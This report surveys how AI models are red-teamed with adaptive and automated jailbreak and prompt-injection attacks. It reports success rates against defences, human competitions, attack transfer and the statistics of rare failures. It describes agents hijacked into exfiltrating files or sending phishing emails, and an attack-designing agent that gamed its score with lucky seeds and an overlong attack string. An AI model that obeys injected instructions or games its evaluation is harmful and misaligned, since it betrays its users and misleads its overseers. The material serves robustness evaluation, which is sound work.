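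### Agents that design the search

In all these methods, people design the search and a program runs it. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) gave the design work to AI agents. The agents received more than 30 published attack algorithms, the algorithms' past results and a program that scored new algorithms within a fixed computing budget. They then wrote an algorithm, tested it, studied the result and tried again without human help.

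The best algorithm an agent wrote succeeded 80% of the time on 40 held-out requests against an open safety filter, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. The agents mostly recombined and tuned known methods, and they did much worse without the library of earlier algorithms. The attacks need white-box access, so nobody can run them directly on a closed commercial model.

One agent began to game the score when it could no longer find real improvements, for example by searching for lucky random seeds and using a longer attack string than the rules allowed. Its training score improved sharply, but its results on held-out requests did not.

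Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AutoRISE*, applied the idea to models that return only text. A coding agent repeatedly edited a program that generates attacks, and three models from different companies judged the replies by majority vote. To test how much the agent's freedom mattered, the researchers ran three versions against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds each. In the later rounds, the agent averaged a 46% success rate when it could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program.

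The method also found weaknesses in stronger models. Prompts from eight existing collections succeeded against GPT-5.4 in at most 1.4% of cases, while 200 prompts from AutoRISE's search succeeded in 12.2%. The researchers kept only prompts that had already worked at least once on GPT-5.4 or on o4-mini, the other target, so 12.2% is not the success rate of the search itself, but an attacker would also keep the successful prompts. The same 200 prompts succeeded in 8.5% of cases on GPT-5.2, which was not used in the search, while the existing collections again reached at most 1.4%. AutoRISE's two full runs, one against these models and one against weaker ones, cost $116 in total and took about 15 hours.

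Automated search doesn't always beat a fixed list of attacks. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran five existing search methods on one set of cases, then gave each method a single attempt at every new case. The targets were three open models, each running in two coding agents. The best method, a version of AutoRISE, succeeded in 32.8% of new cases on average, compared with 37.0% for the attacks published with the benchmarks. This shows that success on one set of cases may not carry over to another. It doesn't show that the search methods would lose if they could search on each new case, because here they had to reuse what they had learned elsewhere, without retries.

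Mao and colleagues' method reached 47.0%. Before each attack, an agent has to state why it should work and what result would refute that explanation, and the method keeps only explanations that repeated tests support. Part of its lead came from using stronger models to do the research. When it used the same model as the other methods against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it tied with the best of the four methods compared on one benchmark and led by one point on another and 11 points on the third.

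One of their checks shows why held-out cases matter. In one setting, removing the component that reviews the explanations lowered the success rate during the search only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but the rate on held-out cases fell by 17.8 percentage points.

### Results on newer models

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, tested prompt injection on agents that operate a computer through its screen, keyboard and terminal. They hid instructions in a forum post that the agent would read during its task. The benchmark's fixed, hand-written injection succeeded 4% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and never against Gemini 3.5 Flash. An automated search that learned from each failure raised those rates to 24% and 28%. Xiong and colleagues checked the computer's state instead of asking a model to judge, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent also completed the user's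 real task.

The search could make up to ten attempts at each of its 50 cases, so repetition may explain part of the increase. It also received a record of the agent's screens and actions, which someone posting on a forum wouldn't normally have. But lessons from attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6 improved attacks on both newer models without further feedback. An attacker could therefore practise on one model and use the lessons against another.

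GPT-5.6's scores varied widely with the choice of attacks. After OpenAI trained it partly on attacks from GPT-Red, it withstood every human-written attack in the dataset from the prompt-injection competition, though a grading error initially counted one as a success. When GPT-Red searched for new attacks in the same scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. On other tests, which used strong attacks or types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the tests.

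These results suggest that training a model against a strong search can make it much harder to attack. But since GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-Red may be a weaker test of it than an equally capable attacker that tends to use different methods.

### When a search finds nothing

The best prompt a search finds sets only a lower limit on the worst case. Perez and colleagues say that if none of their generated questions had caused harm, this would have been evidence of low risk for questions of that kind. It wouldn't have ruled out rare exceptions. If one prompt in a million works, there is a 61% chance that half a million random prompts will all fail.

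A guided search should do better than random guessing, but it can still miss a prompt that works. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two leading search methods of the time on the chatbot Vicuna, and neither succeeded in more than 8% of cases. This could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak.

To find out which, they built test cases with known solutions. They started with pieces of text that GPT-2, a small early model, almost always continued in the same way. They tried up to a million openings for each piece and found some that led to a rare continuation. They then ran the two search methods to see whether either could find any opening with the same effect. One solved 11.1% of these cases and the other 3.1%. When the methods were allowed ten times as many tokens, the rates rose to only 30.6% and 9.5%.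 The methods' failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better searches would succeed on text models. Zou and colleagues published such a search a month later, and it worked on models without special defences.

A failed search with one method is also weak evidence that other methods would fail. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, gradient search succeeded on 36% of requests to Qwen3 4B, while refinement by another model succeeded on 98%. On a version with extra safety training, the rates were 67% for gradient search and 75% for refinement. Testers would therefore conclude that the training had made the model less safe if they used only gradient search, and safer if they used only refinement.

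Stopping an automated search too early can also be misleading. When Gautam and colleagues ran AutoRISE against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, its initial techniques stalled at a success rate of 1% to 2%. Nearly all the successful prompts came from two techniques the agent devised later. A tester who stopped before then would have reported that both models were almost completely resistant.

Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack should at least pass tests with known solutions before anyone relies on it to evaluate a model. An attack that passes can still miss prompts that work, but if it finds none, a weak search is a less likely explanation.

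## Attacks developed against a particular model or defence

Attack prompts become less effective once developers know about them and use them to train models and build filters. Google, for example, looks for new kinds of prompt injection against the AI features of its Workspace office software, catalogues them and tries to deploy defences before attackers use them. A fixed suite of published attacks therefore becomes easier to pass. A drop in a model's failure rate on the suite may mean that the model has become harder to manipulate in general, or only that its developer has dealt with the attacks on the list.

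Suppose that 1,000 prompts within the threat model work against a model, and that a test suite contains 50 of them. The developer trains the model on those 50, and the training also stops 150 similar prompts. The attack success rate on the suite falls from 100% to 0%, but 800 prompts still work. The rate would also be 0% if the training had stopped all 1,000. A tester needs attacks that the developer hasn't seen to tell these two situations apart. The most informative are adaptive attacks, which the attacker changes in response to how the model or defence behaves.

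Training on known attacks usually helps against some unknown ones too. SecurityWeek reported that TAP, an automated search for injections that work, succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind (2025) said its training had lowered the attack success rate but warned that "no model is completely immune". Wallace and colleagues point out that models can quickly overfit to patterns in a limited set of attacks and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

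### From 11% to 81% on one model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured this gap in an experiment published in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests in AgentDojo, an environment from ETH Zurich for studying prompt injection. AgentDojo simulates four settings in which an AI agent might work (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking), each with its own tools and tasks. In every test, the agent comes across an injection while working on a legitimate task for its user, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

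CAISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. It was one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's own attacks, and much more resistant than the earlier version. Anyone who looked only at those attacks would have concluded that Anthropic had largely solved the problem.

Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, using a random subset of the user tasks in the Workspace setting, and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks.

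The 81% was measured on held-out tasks, so it doesn't simply reflect details of the tasks the red-teamers had practised on. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the red-teamers hadn't used while writing them. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the target environment.

The new attacks differed from the old ones in that Anthropic had not seen them and the red-teamers had fitted them to this model. The experiment can't show how much each difference contributed. Running the new attacks on the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have helped, since an attack that exploits a peculiarity of the upgraded model should succeed less often there. CAISI also doesn't say how long the red-teamers worked, so we don't know how much effort an 81% success rate takes. But the 11% rate clearly underestimated what a small expert team could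 achieve.

A fixed suite also tests only the attacker goals it includes. CAISI added goals that AgentDojo left out, including running a program from an untrusted address, copying a user's files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried these out too. Success rates varied widely between goals, so an average could hide a dangerous weakness. CAISI highlights running a malicious script, which often succeeded and could enable many other attacks.

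### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues applied the same reasoning to twelve of the defences that researchers and companies add to models. Some change the prompt to emphasise the user's task, some train the model on examples of attacks, some use a separate model as a filter, and some check for manipulation using information that the attacker isn't supposed to have. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

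For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it to the target. The options were gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human red-teaming. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from a reported 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attack to 96% with the tuned attack.

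The table shows some of the attack success rates, in percent, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. "Fixed" is a hand-written injection that comes with AgentDojo, and "adaptive" is an evolutionary search with up to 800 queries per scenario. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change the prompt, MELON compares two runs of the model, and the other defences are filters.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
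|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence. A designer who used it to test a new defence on this model would have measured a perfect result even if the defence did nothing. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defence.

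Against GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of the undefended scenarios but in about half of those with Spotlighting or PIGuard, so these defences helped. PromptGuard made no difference. Small gaps, such as 75% against 69%, mean little because there were only 80 scenarios and the search's results vary from run to run. The attack's higher success rate against Protect AI isn't evidence that this defence makes the model more vulnerable, because the researchers left out some attacker tasks when they tested it.

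PIGuard was the most resistant filter on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the model completed, from 74% without a defence to 39%. A filter that blocks much of the material an agent has to read will stop some attacks, but it will also keep the agent from doing useful work.

Testing with fixed attacks can also lead a developer to choose the defence that is weaker against an attacker who adapts. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two training methods, ACT and BCT, on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. BCT did better against fixed attacks. But when the researchers trained an attacker against each version of the model, the attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

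### Budgets and the choice of attack

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. Their success rates therefore don't show how much a defence slows an attacker down. A defence that turns ten minutes' work into a month's work is valuable even if it eventually fails. For this reason, other tests measure the price of an attack, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found to differ more than a hundredfold between leading models.

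The attacks in the twelve-defence study didn't always need many queries, though. In scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 38 and 110 for GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence. The search also had better feedback than most real attackers would get, including the filters' confidence scores.

Ma and colleagues removed most of these advantages. Their attacker doesn't know which defence is in place, learns only whether an injection succeeded, and gets six rounds of revision for each target. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack never worked, while the adaptive one succeeded in 28.0% of cases. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fixed attack also never worked, and the adaptive one succeeded in only 4.6%. Even a limited adaptive attack can find failures that a fixed one misses, but 4.6% is far below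 the 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured for PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and scenarios differ, so the attackers' budgets and feedback may not explain the whole gap. Both rates are hard to interpret unless the tester also reports what the attacker could do.

For estimating worst-case vulnerability, choosing a different attack for each defence is more realistic than using a single generic attack, because a real attacker would also pick the method that suits the target. It would be unfair in a comparison of defences, though, and Nasr and colleagues say that their rates aren't comparable from one defence to another. They followed each defence's original test, so "success" meant getting a model to output a particular phrase in one case and to help with a harmful request in another.

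A more serious limitation is that Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data, because the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The failure of all twelve defences they tested therefore doesn't show that every kind of defence fails. Ma and colleagues tested several defences that restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise an attack. One of them, CaMeL, tracks where each piece of information came from and was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models. Progent, which limits the agent's use of tools, kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of user task and reduced usefulness by at most seven points.

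*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was a check in ordinary program code, which examined each reply before the user received it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. A program can easily search for a known secret, so this success may not extend to harms that are harder to define.

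A failed adaptive attack, like any search that finds nothing, is weak evidence of robustness. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a method for training agents to resist prompt injection and claims robustness only against fixed attacks. The paper also reports an adaptive attack, but the attacker received no signal it could use to improve. The paper does not count the attack's failure as a success for the method, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

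### Human and automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also organised a competition in which more than 500 people attacked defended and undefended agents for $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison is between a crowd and a single run of a search program. Participants bring different ideas and only one of them needs to succeed, while a search that starts badly may never recover. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. One skilled person therefore did roughly as well as one search run, and much of the crowd's lead may have come from the variety of its ideas. Nasr and colleagues expect that running the search several times from scratch would improve its results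 considerably.

The crowd eventually succeeded in every scenario, but most individual submissions failed. In one scenario, where MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded. The rate per submission measures how often a single attempt works, while the rate per scenario measures how often at least one attempt does. A reader who confuses them could take the same result for near-perfect safety or for complete failure.

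GPT-Red has since outperformed human competitors on scenarios from a later and larger competition.

### A competition with thirteen targets

The security company Gray Swan ran that competition in late 2025 with support from AI companies and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Participants placed their injections in emails, web pages, code and similar material. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final reply to the user.

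Participants found 8,648 successful attacks and broke every model at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, 0.5% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. But participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that these differences didn't consistently follow the models' general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the competition but did worst.

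The rates are averages over every attempt, from beginners' first guesses to experts' polished attacks, so they aren't an upper bound on how often the best attacks succeed. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models that people had originally broken with them, at least half worked again, a far higher rate than 0.5%. Dziemian and colleagues call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-step attacks because the conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off their additional filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. These conditions are good reasons to expect fewer successes in ordinary use.

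Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, takes this to mean that more effort always produced more successful attacks. The rise doesn't show that participants kept discovering new weaknesses, because they could reuse a method that worked. The organisers removed exact duplicates but counted slightly edited copies as new attacks. One person submitted a family of 63 almost identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

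Participants also spread their effort unevenly, and the organisers ran each attack only once per model during the competition, so small differences between models are unreliable. These limitations are much less likely to explain the gap between 0.5% and 8.5%, because between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate.

### Why attacks transfer from robust models to weaker ones

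After the competition, the organisers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

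Part of this asymmetry is to be expected from selection. In a simplified example, an attack works when its strength exceeds a model's threshold, which is 3 for a weak model and 8 for a robust one. Every attack that broke the robust model is stronger than 8, so it also breaks the weak model. The attacks that broke the weak model may have a strength of only 4 or 5, and those fail against the robust one.

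Real models fit the picture of a single threshold only loosely. If they differed only in that threshold, all 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 would have worked on the other models too, but some failed. Some of these failures come from chance, since the same attack doesn't always work twice even on the same model. Others probably reflect weaknesses peculiar to Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to get past robust safety training exploits a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions, which many models share. In their view, simple tricks are enough for a weakly trained model, but developers of robust models have already trained against them. This explanation fits the results, though the transfer experiment doesn't test it directly. Participants could also adapt a method they had seen succeed on one model to others, which may have made attacks look more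 transferable than they would if people had developed them separately.

The success rate of a fixed suite depends on which models its attacks came from, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. Gray Swan published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model in the competition. This makes them safe to publish, but using them to test those closed models would give a success rate close to zero. The full set of 2,679 attacks has a milder form of the same problem, since most of them come from less robust models. Only 2.5% of the set succeeded against Opus 4.5.

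It can also mislead people who compare an old model with its successor. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 45% of the attacks in the set, and Gemini 3 Pro on 16%. The set contains attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but the comparison favours it.

### Stronger attackers and newer models

By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed on less than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether these models had therefore become immune to prompt injection. Their attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and look at one another's best attempts. Together, the agents can query the target up to 320 times per scenario.

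The researchers built 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is a random action unrelated to the user's task. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the injection is meant to make the agent record blood-pressure readings. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each attacking model succeeded.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
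|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon was much more resistant than the older Gemini models and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Testers who used only the weaker attackers would have found no failures in it, but with Argon itself as the attacker and the full number of queries, the success rate was 34%. An adaptive test can therefore go out of date, like a list of prompts, because the attacker has to improve as the target does.

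Argon also did much better when it could save strategies that had worked and use them in later scenarios. The share of scenarios in which it succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries rose from 65% to 95%.

The harmless goals make the results harder to apply to real attacks. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to measure whether a model follows instructions that it should ignore, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that records unwanted blood-pressure readings might still refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger. The researchers argue that an attacker could cause harm through a series of harmless-looking steps, but they didn't test such sequences. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model.

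In a smaller test with those defences on, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, using the open model GLM-5.3 as the attacker. They succeeded in six (7.5%) within 25 queries, while an existing adaptive attack succeeded in two (2.5%). Both rates are far below those in the table. Success rates depend on the target, the goals, the attacker and the budget, and the high rates for harmless actions shouldn't be read as rates of serious harm.

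### When an old jailbreak still works

Fixed prompts are sometimes enough to show how easily a model can be manipulated. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and that all 50 worked.

Test results for a later DeepSeek model depended heavily on which prompts the list contained. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request in its plain form. The researchers then added an unchanged jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it succeeded on 100% of the requests. They estimate that an attacker would need about 15 minutes to use it. Two other attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time and took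 an estimated 45 and 150 minutes of work.

The public jailbreak was enough to expose this weakness, without an adaptive attack. A suite of plain requests would have missed it completely, but adding the jailbreak would have revealed it with almost no extra effort. Developers don't always patch known attacks, so it makes sense to try those before searching for new ones. When anyone can download a model's weights, the discovery also comes too late for copies already in use, because the developer can't patch them.

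Some collections of old jailbreaks would have missed this failure. Ubicloud, a cloud company, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench and scored its resistance at 93.5 out of 100. The requests and scoring differed from those in *Security Stress Test*, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but a list has to include recent attacks on related models to catch such failures.

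DeepSeek released an updated version in August 2026 and commissioned an independent test of it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that it was substantially safer than its predecessor, but that its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under adaptive jailbreaks, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails added outside the model raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, but anyone who downloads and runs the model can leave them out.

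## Repeated attempts and rare failures

Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware can send it the same request as often as they like. People who use a model through a company's website can retry too, at least until the company blocks them. A popular model also answers so many requests that very unlikely failures will happen to someone, even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. A test that collects one reply per prompt is a poor measure of these risks.

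### How small chances add up

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that for many prompts, the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour is below 1% but above zero. These prompts include jailbreaks that a model refuses nearly every time. A tester who sends each jailbreak once will usually conclude that it doesn't work.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench switch off random word choice, which makes rare failures even harder to see. A prompt that would get a harmful answer for one user in twenty can then show a failure rate of 0, no matter how many times the tester repeats it.

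To find the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries, start with the chance that there are none. The reply to *x₁* is safe with probability 1 − *p(x₁)*, the reply to *x₂* with probability 1 − *p(x₂)*, and so on. If the replies are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is the product of these numbers, so

at least one failure = 1 − ( 1 − *p(x₁)* ) × ( 1 − *p(x₂)* ) × … × ( 1 − *p(xₙ)* ).

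If three prompts have failure chances of 1%, 2% and 5%, the chance that all three replies are safe is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 92.2%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 7.8%. If someone sends the same prompt *k* times and each reply has a failure chance of *p*, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 replies. A tester who checks 1,000 replies has only a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure. With 10,000 replies the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. A million similar requests from users would produce about 100 failures.

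An attacker can make repeated attempts by targeting many victims once each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that someone who hides an instruction in an email can send it to a thousand inboxes. If an AI agent reads each email and the instruction has an independent 0.1% chance of working on each agent, there is a 63% chance that it works on at least one.

### What a thousand safe replies rule out

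If a test of 1,000 requests finds no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero. To see how far above, write *q* for that rate. The chance of getting 1,000 safe replies in a row is then (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.3%:

( 1 − 0.003 )¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a model passes all 1,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For other test sizes, again with no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

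At a rate of 0.3%, a million similar requests would produce about 3,000 failures. The test can't rule out that many, but it doesn't show they are likely, and the real number could be zero. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, a tester would need about three million safe replies and no unsafe ones.

This calculation assumes that each kind of request is as common in the test as in use. If a model never fails on a list of openly harmful requests, the result puts an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail on a million requests of that kind. It is much weaker evidence about requests from ordinary users, and weaker still about prompts that an attacker tailors to the model.

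The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, which wasn't the case in Anthropic's September 2026 browser tests of Fable 5.1. Anthropic placed injections in 110 simulated browser tasks and ran each task ten times, with safeguards that screen both what the agent reads and what it tries to do. None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.27%. But ten runs of the same task have a lot in common. If they always turned out the same way, the test would amount to only 110 independent trials, and the bound would be 2.7%. The appropriate bound is probably between the two.

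The attacks in this test also came from work on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so neither bound covers attacks developed specifically against Fable 5.1. The result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is safer than its predecessor, Fable 5, which failed once in the same 1,100 attempts. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts would have a 33% chance of no failures in 1,100.

### Why averages can't predict the effect of retrying

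Two models with the same average failure rate can differ greatly in how often they fail under repeated attempts. For example, two models might be tested on the same 100 harmful requests. One has a 1% chance of failing on each request, while the other always fails on one request and never on the remaining 99. With one reply per request, both fail once on average, so the tester can't tell them apart. If an attacker sends every request 100 times, the first model fails at least once on about 63 of the requests, while the second still fails on only one.

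The share of requests that fail at least once in *k* attempts is

average over *r* of ( 1 − ( 1 − *p(r)* )ᵏ ),

where *p(r)* is the failure chance for request *r*. Putting the average failure rate into the shorter formula gives a higher number than this unless all requests are equally risky. A tester therefore can't work out the effect of repetition from a single average and has to measure it.

CAISI tested repeated attempts on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using five of the attacker's tasks. These ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per attack to 80% after 25 attempts, and the rates for individual tasks also changed considerably. CAISI concludes that repeated testing may be more realistic when an attacker can easily retry.

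If every attack had had the same 57% chance of success on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts, but about a fifth apparently never worked. The single-attempt rate was therefore an average of attacks that usually worked and attacks that hardly ever did. With repeated attempts, more of the first group succeeded, but much of the second still failed.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5 follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark, strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. This assumption works fairly well for a few attempts and badly for many, because the easy cases succeed early and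 the remaining ones are harder.

In December 2024, Hughes and colleagues described an attack based on repetition in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. The attacker makes *N* attempts at the same request and keeps any that succeeds. They don't have to learn anything from the refusals, but they do need a way to recognise a success, and more attempts also produce more false alarms. Jones and colleagues cite this work for its finding that the share of requests a model eventually answers grows predictably with the number of attempts. Their own study tries to make a more specific prediction about how dangerous the worst prompt in a large collection will be.

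### Forecasting the worst prompt

The upper bound of 0.3% treats 1,000 safe replies as 1,000 identical results. But some of those prompts may have come much closer to failing than others, and Jones and colleagues use that information. Their method has six steps:

1. Take a sample of prompts, say 1,000, and estimate *p(x)* for each one.
2. Convert each probability into an elicitation score, which is −log( −log *p(x)* ). A probability of 0.1% gives a score of −1.93, 1% gives −1.53, and 50% gives 0.37. Riskier prompts have higher scores.
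3. Keep the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of prompts that score at least as high. In a sample of 1,000, that is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line through these ten points: log(share) = *a* × score + *b*. The slope *a* is negative because fewer prompts reach the higher scores.
5. Extend the line. The riskiest of *n* prompts should have a score that about one prompt in *n* reaches, so set the share to 1/*n* and solve for the score, which gives −( log *n* + *b* ) / *a*.
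6. Convert that score back into a probability with *p* = exp( −exp( −score ) ).

The table shows an invented example. The first two rows are points on the line within the sample of 1,000 prompts, and the others are forecasts.

| Share of prompts | Elicitation score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

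No prompt in the sample fails much more than 1% of the time, so a tester who sent each prompt once would probably see few failures or none. But the worst of 100,000 similar prompts should fail almost one time in five.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for floods, record temperatures and other rare events. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which appears as a straight line on this kind of plot. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the trend to estimate the temperature deeper down.

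### How accurate the forecasts were

To check their forecasts against measured results, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had developed them.

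The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The bell curve probably did worse because it depends mostly on typical prompts, while the danger comes from unusual ones. When the forecasts used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

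Some of the misses were very large, though. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and measured as differences between probabilities, the average errors were all below 0.02. For example, a forecast of one in a billion when the truth is one in a million is off by a factor of 1,000, but the prompt almost never works in either case.

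The probabilities were so small because most of the experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence. The researchers could calculate that from the model's word probabilities without generating any replies. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many sentences, so this measure understates the chance of a harmful answer.

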